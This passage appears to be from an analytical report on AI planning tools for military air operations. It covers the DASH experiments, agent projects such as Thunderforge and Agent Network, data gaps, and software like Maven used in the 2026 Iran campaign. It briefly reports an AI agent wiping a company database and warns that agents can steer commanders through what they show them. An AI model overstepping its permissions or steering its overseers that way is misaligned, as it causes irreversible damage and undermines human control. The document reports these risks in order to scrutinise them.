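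The human crews may have scored low because the scenario was hard, because 19 minutes was too short, or because they were unused to planning with other services' systems. A MAAP team has several hours and a specialist for most aircraft types, so the 48 percent score doesn't show how many of its missions would fail. But if people did about as badly on the different task in DASH 2 in July, then the software that matched their accuracy there was not very accurate.

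The 97 percent figure is also weak evidence about the kind of error General Claude had described, because the simulation could not fully include weather. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. That is encouraging, but a plan without hallucinations can still assign the wrong sensor for cloudy weather.

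### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in an experiment called MASH. One program recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapon systems for each action, and a third added the support and timing. Six companies and a military team took part. In each simulation, the three programs came from different companies, and orchestrator software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Crews saw the same screen whichever programs were running. The crews, which included members of the Space Force, also looked for faults in the software's reasoning and reported them to the developers sitting behind them.

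The only published measure of speed is a comment by Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the tool they finished five or six. This is one person's estimate, and his team had a week's practice by then. But it covers the whole job, including the work people did, so it is probably a better guide to the practical benefit than the 400-fold figure.

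In July, Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and early trends resembled the previous results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The Air Force has not published the share of MASH plans that were viable. This share matters more when programs work in sequence, because each builds on the previous one's output. If each of the three programs were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. Someone checking the results between steps could catch some errors, but would use up some of the time saved.

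The latest publicly documented round ran from 13 to 23 July 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) asked for software for a function named "posture and sustain assets", which would find gaps, weigh trade-offs and assess possible countermoves. It offered each participant up to $36,000, from a budget of about $216,000. These sums are very small for military software, which fits the series' purpose of learning what to ask for in later contracts. A photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes the task differently, as recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. Companies may have worked on both tasks.

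A member of the Space Force led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The laboratory's software measured runs with and without the companies' tools and immediately showed both groups the results. Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which the U.S. Space Force (2026) posted on 8 September, gives no figures for speed, quantity or viability. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Viability is harder to score on such problems because two experienced officers may disagree about which plan is better.

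### A German trial

The German Air Force ran a similar trial three years before the first DASH. *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2* (Meeuwissen, 2025), written for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited research center in Germany, describes the trial. The project began by studying the staff of an air headquarters during a 2019 exercise. The hardest work was planning large strike packages, in which aircraft of different types attack together, and few people were qualified to do it.

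The project then trained an AI agent on thousands of such scenarios and took it to the Kalkar Sky exercise in February 2022. The agent matched aircraft and weapons with targets and chose routes that accounted for enemy forces. It worked from the same data as the human planners, and the commander could choose its plan or theirs. Changing the settings produced alternative plans almost immediately.

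The agent took no more than 30 seconds to produce what Meeuwissen calls a limited air plan. The plan covered only attacks on known targets, in daylight and good weather. The trial did not evaluate refueling, defensive fighters or the enemy's moves in the air. People would still have had to add timings and coordinate the attack with other missions. Meeuwissen considers the trial a success on a very small scale, but he gives no score for the plans and does not say how often the commander preferred the agent's. The organizers were still looking for a team within NATO to continue the work when he wrote.

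### From a few strikes to a day's order

DASH 2 had about 20 problems, compared with a couple of hundred missions a day in Qatar and perhaps a thousand in a large war. A bigger simulation could match those numbers fairly easily, but the missions in a day's order also compete for the same aircraft and tankers.

Suppose the software recommends a good plan for each of two targets, and both plans use the tanker on Track Elm that Hawthorn needs. Each plan is viable by itself, so scoring plans one at a time would count both as successes, even if the tanker has fuel for only one. The Air Force has not published how often the best plans for different problems could all be flown together. As publicly described, none of the experiments produced the rest of the package, such as the airspace control order and the special instructions.

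If 97 percent of the missions in a large order of 200 were viable, six would fail, and staff would have to check all 200 to find them. At two minutes each, the checks would take less than seven hours, and several planners could divide them up the day before. Checking may therefore be practical for the MAAP team, even though it would remove much of the benefit on the operations floor, the setting that DASH simulates.

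Faster planning would not necessarily shorten the three-day cycle either, because AI cannot speed up all of it. Meeuwissen points out that part of this time gives units notice of what they will have to do and lets planners manage weapons and aircraft several days ahead.

The experimenters present their software as an aid to planners, not a replacement for them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a skeptic, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and "a good foundation". Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who prepares options for a general, and General Claude expected people to keep checking the plans and making the decisions "for the foreseeable future". Meeuwissen suggests that human planners could start from the German agent's plan and add the details.

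This answers the complaint that the plans are incomplete, since a planner can see that a refueling time is missing and add it. It is less convincing for subtle errors, because a planner who does not know which fifth of the plan is wrong has to check all of it. The fairest test would compare how long crews take to finish a machine-made draft with how long they take starting from nothing, holding both to the same standard. The measurements from July 2026 may already allow that comparison, but the Air Force has not published them.

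## AI agents for planning staffs and the next air operations center, 2025 to 2026

Each program in the DASH experiments did one job, and in MASH the Air Force needed separate orchestrator software to pass results from one to the next. An AI agent could do more of this coordination itself. An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and solvers and checking the results as it goes. In a team of agents, several agents divide the steps among themselves.

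MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works mainly for the Pentagon, has tested a small team of this kind in a project called ASCEND, which plans drone flights. A manager agent directs the work and declares when the task is complete. A researcher agent looks up facts in reference material, and a mission planner agent generates the route. The developers asked for a flight from Biggs Airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, seven miles along the river, and back. The agents found the most direct route that avoided the no-fly zones and kept to the altitude limits, and drew it on a map.

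Daniel Stabile, who worked on the project, could not get a small, cheap model to plan missions, but a slower and more expensive one succeeded. The laboratory has published this one route but no success rate, and planning for a single drone doesn't involve sharing tankers among flights. The Federal Aviation Administration took up the work in October 2025 to generate new aircraft routes, and a Pentagon office is sponsoring a follow-up on uncrewed systems.

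### How agents would build and repair a strike plan

No public account describes agents that build a whole air tasking order, but companies, researchers and the Pentagon have described or tested most of the parts. The invented Hawthorn mission can show how those parts would fit together.

An agent would first turn the air operations directive into numbers and rules that other software can use. Suppose the directive gives top priority to cutting an enemy division off from its headquarters before it attacks at dawn. The agent then has to give Hawthorn's command bunker a high value and set a deadline for striking it. Park and colleagues thought this step needed the most precision, so it is a sensible place for a person to check the agent's work. Army researchers are studying the problem with COA-GPT, a testbed for courses of action made by agents, and regularly try it out with soldiers. According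 to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a major scientific hurdle is communicating intent clearly to machines. The testbed therefore lets leaders direct the agents by drawing on a shared map.

Next, an agent would query databases for the approved targets, the no-strike list, and the aircraft, crews, weapons and fuel available that night. The language model would write the query, but the numbers should come directly from the database. If the model filled a gap with a plausible figure, a flight could take off without enough fuel.

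The agent would then pass the data to an optimizer, which would match aircraft with targets. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly favor leaving scheduling to established algorithms and giving language models only narrow jobs. They warn against relying on a "massive, likely-to-hallucinate" language model to do everything.

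The agent's judgment matters most when the optimizer finds no solution. If no tanker can give Hawthorn 24,000 pounds of fuel at 03:30, the agent might try a later strike, two aircraft instead of four, or a squadron from another base. Each option relaxes a requirement that somebody set for a reason, so the agent should report which one it relaxed.

A simulation would then test the plan against events that the optimizer's formula leaves out. Scale AI, a company that sells agents to the Pentagon, describes this step in *The Agentic Coalition* (2026). Its agents run a simulator, analyze the result and start further runs with changed variables. For Hawthorn, one run might delay the tanker by ten minutes and another might add a missile battery near the bunker. A thousand runs can show that a plan is fragile, but they all share the simulator's assumptions, so more runs won't correct an error such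 as understating the range of enemy missiles.

Before anyone approved the plan, ordinary code would check it against fixed rules, such as whether each flight has enough fuel, whether the aircraft can carry the weapon, and whether any target is on the no-strike list. These checks should be separate from the language model that read the directive, because a model that got a rule wrong once could easily get it wrong again. The agent could send harder questions, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, to the lawyers and targeting staff.

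After the air component commander approved the master air attack plan, software would add call signs, radio frequencies and other details and write the air tasking order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think existing tools can probably produce this order and the airspace control order, which have rigid formats designed for machines. They see more use for language models in the special instructions, which people have to read, and in preparing versions that the United States can release to each ally.

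An agent would also watch for changes after the order went out. Suppose the tanker on Track Elm breaks down at 02:50. The agent would find every mission that needs its fuel, run the optimizer again and offer a duty officer several repairs. The best repair on paper might change many missions that crews have already prepared for, so planners could add a penalty to the formula:

minimize expected target value left + λ × number of missions changed

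In the earlier example of sorties A and B, losing a tanker meant B could reach only target 2. Changing B's mission alone left a value of 11.44, while changing both missions left 6.8. Moving A as well is worthwhile only if λ is less than 4.64. With a higher λ, the software would leave A's mission unchanged, even though the attack would be much weaker. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the burden a late change puts on the crews, as well as the value of each target.

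The table shows how far each step has got in public, and whether it requires permission to change a system that forces are using.

| Step | Closest public evidence | Permission to change a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guidance | Army experiments with soldiers; only proposed for air tasking orders | Not needed |
| Query the data | An agent looked up airspace limits for one drone route | Not needed; the agent only reads |
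| Run an optimizer | Solvers and the DASH programs work in simulations; no public test of an agent using a solver to build a full order | Not needed |
| Run a simulation | Scale AI describes agents in development that do this | Not needed |
| Check the rules | Agents kept one drone route within altitude limits and out of no-fly zones | Not needed |
| Write the order | KRADOS builds real orders in Qatar, but people operate it | Needed to store and send the order |
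| Watch for changes and propose repairs | Only proposed for air tasking orders | Needed only if the agent enters the repair itself |

An agent could therefore do most of the work without being able to change anything outside its own draft. Some military software already has wider permissions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, can send target assignments and fire orders directly to the Army's artillery system once a person approves them. That link doesn't require an agent, but an agent connected to it could also use it.

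Scale AI would let agents take urgent but reversible actions, such as redirecting surveillance. It would still require human approval for operational tasking and explicit human authorization for strikes. But redirecting a surveillance drone may not be fully reversible, because the missile launcher it was watching may drive away before a controller can send the drone back.

### Thunderforge and the 36 percent figure

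The best-known American project for planning agents is Thunderforge. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had brought programmers to the Qatar center in 2016, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system combines Scale AI's agents with Microsoft's language models and Lattice, a software platform from the defense company Anduril. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

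These commands work at a higher level than an air operations center. The innovation unit listed Thunderforge's purposes as "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment," according to Defense One (2025). A theater command might use it to compare ways of defending an island chain or to decide how many tankers each operation should get. The air operations center would still have to turn the result into missions. Scale AI says a theater plan can take up to two years to write, so its agents are meant to shorten a very different process from the three-day tasking cycle.

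The Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said this would be its first use of online AI tools for the purpose, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The command does not appear to have published results.

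Scale AI expects the biggest early benefit to come from simulation. Staffs often skip wargaming in a crisis because a few specialists need days or weeks to set up and run the models. Agents would let ordinary planners request a simulation in plain language. *Media Monitor* (2026), a short news summary of a Breaking Defense item, reports that agents can build a scenario in hours instead of weeks. If so, planners could test many more ideas, though someone would still have to check that each scenario represents the enemy sensibly.

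The most widely advertised result is a 36 percent time saving. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a web page Scale AI sponsored to promote an e-book, offers to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* makes the narrower claim that, in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups and their work was as good or better.

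Mission analysis comes early in planning, before the staff develop and compare courses of action. The staff work out what their orders require, what limits apply and what they need to find out. If a plan takes ten days and mission analysis takes two of them, cutting mission analysis by 36 percent saves about 17 hours, or 7 percent of the total. A 36 percent cut in total planning time would require similar gains in every other step, but the published summary of the test covers only mission analysis.

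The number is ambiguous even for mission analysis. A ten-hour job done "36 percent faster" could take 6.4 hours (36 percent less time) or about 7.4 hours (1.36 times the normal speed). The summary also omits the research organization's name, the number of teams and how quality was measured.

Still, a test with control groups is a better design than running the same crew through a similar problem twice, as in DASH 1. If the teams in both groups finished to the same standard, the figure probably also includes the time people spent checking and correcting what the agents wrote. That would make it more informative about a real staff than the much larger 400-fold gain reported from DASH 2.

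An Army experiment suggests something similar. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a comparison at the Army's Command and General Staff College between a human staff and one that used AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform, for mission analysis. The experimenters wanted to know whether AI could match the quality of the staff's products and whether artificial "personas" could stand in for missing specialists. They reported significant gains in efficiency and success with text, but found that people still had to oversee the work. Success with text is encouraging for reading a directive or drafting special instructions, but it is weaker evidence for an air plan, which consists largely of times, places and quantities that have to agree.

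In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract for help with sifting data and making decisions, five times the size of its September 2025 deal with the company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Dan Tadross, who leads Scale AI's government business, called the contract proof that "the department is eager to adopt this technology". The contract is good evidence of that eagerness but doesn't show how well the agents plan.

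Scale AI has described the role of people in two ways that are in some tension. When the company introduced Thunderforge, it promised that agents would work "always under human oversight". It has also argued that commanders should move from being "in the loop", where they review every piece of data, to being "on the loop", where they set the purpose and direct the machine's logic. Both can hold if people stop checking the inputs but still approve the resulting orders. That approval would mean less, however, because the commander would depend on the agent for the facts as well as the plan.

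The company recognizes part of this problem. *The Agentic Coalition* warns of "wrong influence" as well as wrong answers, since an agent that chooses what a commander sees can steer the decision without making a factual error. It recommends testing whole workflows, including with false and missing data. It describes agents as "already proven" in American pilot projects but leaves the operational evidence to later papers. Its examples, a Russian crisis in the Baltic and a threat to undersea cables, are hypothetical.

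### The January 2026 memorandum and Agent Network

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that made agents an official priority. The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects" covering war, intelligence and office work, according to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*. One, Agent Network, concerns battle management and decision support. Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation, and its results could eventually help agents test plans.

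The Pentagon launched Agent Network on June 25, according to MeriTalk. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads it with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names two contractors, Palantir and the newer company Lumbra, whose software coordinates agents. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds".

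According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the CDAO describes the project's scope as broad, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent can support all of this work without choosing a target, for example by finding a tanker for a strike that an officer has approved. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the agent could also send the tanker its new orders. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation but has not published any results.

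Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports several doubts about the project. Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that language models are unreliable for complex tasks. He reasoned that a model performs a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of text, that it reads or writes. If a task needs more operations than the model has available, the model will give a wrong answer, even if it sounds confident.

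This argument is weaker against an agent than against a model working alone. The model can write more tokens for a harder problem, and the agent can give the calculation to an optimizer that has no such limit. An optimizer that handles 10,000 targets is no less accurate when a language model starts it. But the agent can't use the optimizer to interpret the commander's directive, and any errors in that interpretation would reach the optimizer as valid numbers.

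Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, takes the capabilities more seriously and worries about control. He has watched agents finish in an afternoon work that takes analysts weeks, but he cites a company whose agent wiped a database the company was using. In an air operations center, an agent with permission to edit the current order could do similar damage, which is a good reason to let it work on a copy.

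A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that many offices now let people build their own agents. The official welcomed this but said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. A planning staff would face the same problem on a smaller scale if each division built agents that relied on one another's results.

### Airbus and China

Airbus is designing a much larger collection of agents for European forces. The company quotes Jonathan Debure, who leads the technical work, as saying that it has "defined around 90 specialised agents". A commander would type a task in ordinary words, and a framework would pick the agents to carry it out and show the result on a map. One agent selects relevant images, sensor data and text. Another can send a drone or satellite to collect more information, so it would need permission to redirect real equipment.

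The framework is still in development, and defining an agent is much easier than proving that it works. Airbus hopes the framework will prevent hallucinations and let users trace how the agents reached a result. Choosing a new group of agents for each problem makes testing harder. Ninety agents can form about 44 million groups of five, so testers could examine only a tiny fraction of the groups that a commander's request might produce. They would have to rely on rules that apply to every group, such as one that bars agents from launching anything without approval.

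China is pursuing similar technology. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention its experiments with AI aids for strategic and tactical decisions. In June 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese AI Agents Could Challenge Air and Space Operations, Planning* raised the possibility that Chinese agents would become a problem for air and space planners. The experiments show that China is interested in planning agents, but not that its staffs can already plan faster than American ones.

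### The data that planning software lacks

The hardest part of the workflow may be querying the data, which looks simple. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined how AI could support the middle of the joint air tasking cycle, from target development to production of the order, and concluded that the main obstacle is information about friendly forces. The system they describe does not exist, but they think developers could build it largely from known techniques.

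They give the example of a target that requires four long-range cruise missiles. A squadron has two F-35s available, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two pilots to fly them. An optimizer with only this information would assign the squadron to the target. But pilots need a particular qualification to use the missile, and the squadron may keep that record in its own files, so someone has to call and ask whether the two pilots have it.

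The same problem affects weapons, fuel, aircraft repairs and external fuel tanks. Much of the information is in spreadsheets, slides and notebooks that units treat as local paperwork. Staff currently avoid some of this difficulty by having each unit promise a set number of sorties per day with a general-purpose weapons load. Planners then contact the unit only when a target needs something unusual. This works, but it limits an optimizer to the standard loads, and some of the best plans may need different ones.

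Small error rates also add up. Suppose each of 200 missions depends on four facts: that the aircraft works, the crew is qualified, the weapon is in stock and the tanker has fuel. If each fact in the database is right 98 percent of the time and the errors are independent, about 8 percent of missions, or roughly 16, will depend on at least one wrong fact, even if the optimizer solves its formula perfectly.

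Outdated data causes trouble too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs that build the target list in Excel and PowerPoint, often with separate copies on networks at different classification levels. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list and another keeps working from yesterday's file, the building can stay in the attack plan. A shared database would reduce this risk, but, as with KRADOS, one wrong entry could then reach every user.

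Hegseth's January memorandum addresses the problem by ordering the military services to maintain catalogs of their data and open up the interfaces through which other systems can access the data. It directs the CDAO to enforce this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco welcome the order but point out that a major Pentagon review called for common data standards 20 years ago. Since then, the services have become much better at sharing intelligence and the locations of their units, but they have made little progress with routine records of stocks, repairs and qualifications.

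Part of the reason is that the people who keep these records worry that others will misread them or find mistakes. The worry is reasonable, since "available" might mean that an aircraft can fly now or that mechanics expect to finish it by tonight, and a squadron knows which it meant. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the owners of the data to help design the connections so that they preserve such distinctions.

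Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their confidence in the software on a comparison with FedEx, UPS and Amazon, which use algorithms to assign enormous numbers of packages to vehicles and adjust the schedule during the day. The comparison is more persuasive about data than about planning. These companies know where their vehicles, drivers and packages are, but they don't have to plan for one vehicle to jam a radar before another arrives, or for an enemy trying to shoot their vehicles down. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves doubt that AI can reliably handle weaponeering and detailed tactical planning, which they would leave to experienced people.

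They estimate that AI could speed up steps that take 60 of the cycle's 72 hours: target development (24 hours), weaponeering and allocation (30 hours), and production of the order (6 hours). But target development overlaps with weaponeering by 12 hours, so the three stages together take 48 hours from start to finish. Even if software reduced them to nothing, the cycle would still take a day, because guidance takes 12 hours and units get 12 hours to prepare, unless commanders shortened those periods as well.

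They think allocation, the stage that produces the MAAP, could take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. If it took three hours and nothing else changed, the full cycle would take 57 to 63 hours instead of 72.

Agents might help more with late changes than with the standard cycle. The target list normally closes 36 hours before flying starts. If a commander then decides that several dozen planned targets have become urgent, there are too many for the dynamic targeting cell to handle and too little time to rebuild the order by hand. One of the two CSET researchers saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Software that could trace the effects of each swap and offer a few workable versions of the next day's order would solve this problem, but it would need to know which crews can use which weapons.

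Better data could also make people less careful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers who have learned to double-check information may stop if they believe the system has already done so. They also expect pressure to cut staff and decision time once routine work becomes faster, although difficult judgments may take as long as before.

### The Next-Generation AOC program

The Air Force may put some of these ideas into its next set of air operations center software. On February 18, 2026, Kessel Run announced a program for a Next-Generation AOC. The company SAIC maintains and modernizes the present system under a contract that ends in summer 2027, and Kessel Run wants to build on that work with newer technology. Kessel Run did not mention Block 20 in the announcement, so Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that the new program may be separate from it.

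Kessel Run listed four areas of interest: AI and machine learning "to accelerate decision-making", combining and displaying data from several sources, advanced cybersecurity, and software designed for the cloud. It also warned companies that they would have to connect new systems to old ones.

The schedule has since slipped, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Mulls Draft Solicitation On Future Air Operations Center Weapon System*. The Air Force normally publishes a draft of a request for proposals, the document that describes what companies can bid for, so that they can comment on it.

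| Step | Plan in February 2026 | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | February 2026 | Already complete |
| Draft request for proposals | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Final request for proposals | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Contract award | June 2027 | No new date |

The original plan allowed seven months between the final request and the award. If that interval stays the same, the award would move to August 2027, and the Air Force might have to extend SAIC's contract to avoid a gap. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the Air Force has released the draft, and the final request is not due until January 2027.

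The most detailed public document is the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information* (2026). In it, the Air Force invited companies to submit papers of up to 30 pages by March 20 describing their solutions and their experience as a "full-service systems integrator", the company that makes all the parts work together. It also asked what kind of contract would suit the work and how both sides could measure success. Companies had to be approved before they could see the statement of need and the technical questions. In May the Air Force invited companies to a day of briefings on June 11 at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, and by then it was calling the program the "Revolutionary" AOC.

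Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* lists more requirements, taken from the Air Force's answers to companies. The cloud service must meet at least Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security standard for information classified up to Secret. Computers at the edge of the network, near the users, must also handle information classified Secret or higher. The system must keep working when it loses its connection. The winning company will need a top-secret clearance for its facilities.

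For development, the Air Force is considering an "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract that is exempt from many normal purchasing rules. It would probably use a traditional contract for maintenance. One company asked how the Air Force would prevent "pay-to-play relationships with a small group of vendors", and the Air Force replied that it wanted as much competition as possible.

A flexible contract may save time, but the integrator's role deserves more attention. Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman both ran into serious trouble integrating software they could not change. The public documents do not explain how the next integrator would divide responsibility with Kessel Run, which owns the KRADOS code, or with Parsons, which makes C2Core Air. An integrator would also have little power to make a fighter squadron share its records.

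The Air Force has said even less about what AI should do. In its February announcement, it asks for faster decisions but does not specify which ones, and the public text of its request for information does not mention AI. Neither calls for or rules out an agent that drafts a MAAP, chooses weapons or repairs an order. Neither sets a minimum share of plans that must be viable or specifies which actions a person must approve. The restricted statement of need may cover some of this.

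The requirement to work while disconnected could limit the choice of AI more than anything else in the announcement. The most capable language models usually run in large data centers, so an operations center that lost its cloud connection would have to rely on a model its own computers could run. Stabile's small model could not plan even a single drone mission. Small models have improved since then, but the Air Force would need to test the system with the connection cut, using the model planners would actually have.

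## Strike-planning software in recent wars

Two years before the first DASH experiment, Israel was reportedly using software to match aircraft with targets in real air raids. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes a program called Fire Factory, which starts from targets the military has approved. It calculates the munitions for each raid, ranks thousands of targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. A separate system recommends the targets. If this description is accurate, Fire Factory does much of a MAAP team's work.

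### What Israel has confirmed

The description came from Israeli officials, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) would not comment on specific operations. According to The Japan Times (2023), which carried the same report, an IDF official said that people vet and approve every target and raid plan. Israel does not appear to have published a sample plan or any test results.

Tal Mimran, a law scholar in Jerusalem who has taken part in Israeli deliberations about targets, gave a different account of the program to the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association. He said that Fire Factory sorts intelligence into categories and that another system, Gospel, then turns these into possible targets. In AFCEA's *Targeting Tomorrow*, Fire Factory therefore runs before anyone approves a target, whereas the officials cited by Bloomberg said it starts afterwards. The name may cover several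 functions, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Israeli forces declined to comment to AFCEA.

The evidence for a system called Loham is firmer, because a named officer has described it on the record. Colonel Rotem Bashi commands Matzpen, the IDF's largest software unit. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, he called Loham the core system the air force relies on for planning strikes. It links the list of targets with the available aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces, so commanders can plan waves of hundreds of aircraft. Pilots receive the finished plan through the system. The air force first used Loham in the June 2025 war with Iran. A second program, Gantt-IT, keeps the timetable and helps prevent airstrikes while Israeli troops are at the target.

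Bashi also told The Jerusalem Post, which spells the name LOCHEM, that the system handled all the planning for attacks on Iran in the 2026 war. Neither article connects the system to Fire Factory, so it could be a successor, the same program under a new name, or an unrelated program.

Bashi said that AI tools help build attack plans and give commanders recommendations, but he did not explain whether planners or the software choose which aircraft attacks which target. Loham may search for the best assignment, as an optimizer does, or planners may choose and the software may work out the consequences, as Jigsaw does for tankers. The claim that Israeli software itself assigns the aircraft therefore still rests mainly on the 2023 report.

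### The 2026 campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large bombing campaign against Iran. The US part, Operation Epic Fury, was the most intense American air campaign in a generation, according to *Early Lessons of Epic Fury* (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues, 2026).

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarizes in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the figure for the first ten days in a briefing reported in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Hadley and colleagues give US Central Command's count for 23 March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the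 White House total for the first 38 days.

| Period | Total US targets struck by the end | Average per day within the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 10 | More than 5,000 | About 440 |
| Days 11 to 24 | More than 10,000 | About 360 |
| Days 25 to 38 | More than 13,000 | About 210 |

The averages are rough because each total is a minimum. They also count targets rather than missions, and some of the weapons were missiles fired from ships.

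The US military expected Iran to attack the air operations center at Al Udeid in Qatar, so it moved the staff out beforehand and directed the campaign from Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina from the start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Iranian missiles hit the Qatar center in the first weeks and left it unusable, but nobody was hurt and the air campaign continued. The Air Force had rehearsed the move in a one-day trial in 2019, when its staff at Shaw ran air operations in the Middle East, as Vidal reported at the time in *AFCENT executes command and control of AFCENT from Shaw AFB US*.

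This supports Colonel Coleman's argument that planners should not depend on one building in Qatar. It is weaker evidence on whether the links and cloud services that a distant staff needs are safe, because there is no public account of how hard Iran tried to disrupt them.

It is unclear from the sources consulted which software built the daily air tasking orders. KRADOS is an obvious candidate because the Qatar center had used it for this since 2022, but nobody appears to have confirmed it. US forces had made about 10,000 combat flights by 23 March, roughly 420 a day. That is about twice the "couple hundred" missions that the Qatar version could handle in 2023. If KRADOS did build the orders, the campaign would be the best evidence yet of how it performs under load.

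Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made the best-known claim about AI in the campaign. In a video on 11 March, he said that AI tools could "turn processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that people would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* points out that he did not name the tools. He also did not say which processes he meant, and searching intelligence reports is very different from building a strike plan.

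Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, told senators about a tool that turns top-secret intelligence on Iranian threats into a version that crews are allowed to see. According to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, people needed 20 to 30 minutes to get such a warning to a cockpit, and the tool takes two or three seconds. That is at least 400 times faster, but passing on warnings does not involve choosing targets, aircraft or weapons.

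### How Maven recommends an aircraft and a weapon

Palantir's Maven Smart System was the main AI system in the campaign. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* is one of the fuller public descriptions of how it works.

Maven collects data from more than 150 kinds of sensors, including satellites, drones and radars. Computer vision software recognizes vehicles, equipment and people in images, and Maven places each one on a shared map. It can then nominate up to 1,000 of them an hour as targets.

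For each target, a function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender suggests a weapon and an aircraft or launcher to deliver it. The suggestion depends on which munition suits the target, how long each aircraft or launcher would take to get there, what each is carrying, and where friendly forces are. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven also generates courses of action that include the direction of attack. A commander can then choose a strike package on the screen, whereas staff once had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

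Suppose Maven had been available to the dynamic targeting cell when the missile launcher appeared near Hawthorn's route. The recommender should rank Hawthorn low because of its fuzes and suggest a better-armed flight, which would save the attack coordinator several calls. But the cell would also need to know whether the second flight had a tanker, whether jammers could cover it, and which other mission would lose its aircraft. The factors Sandboxx lists do not include these. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, mentions that Maven can account for fuel, but does not say whether it allocates tankers among many flights.

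As publicly described, Maven's recommender does more of the targeting cell's job than the MAAP team's. It could help with a daily plan by suggesting a pairing for each target, but planners would have to fit the pairings together.

The 1,000 targets an hour is a maximum, and no public figure exists for the rate in Iran. Chad Wahlquist of Palantir has also said that he saw statistics in which 20 intelligence officers did targeting work that once took 2,000. If both numbers applied at once, each officer would have 72 seconds per target. That may be enough time to confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher, but it is hardly enough to find out what a building is used for.

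### What Claude did

Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, and reports of its role differ widely. Klare writes that the Pentagon added Claude to Maven in late 2024. Commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, rank them by importance, and draw up new lists from damage reports. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites two people familiar with the system who said it turned weeks of battle planning into "real-time operations". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

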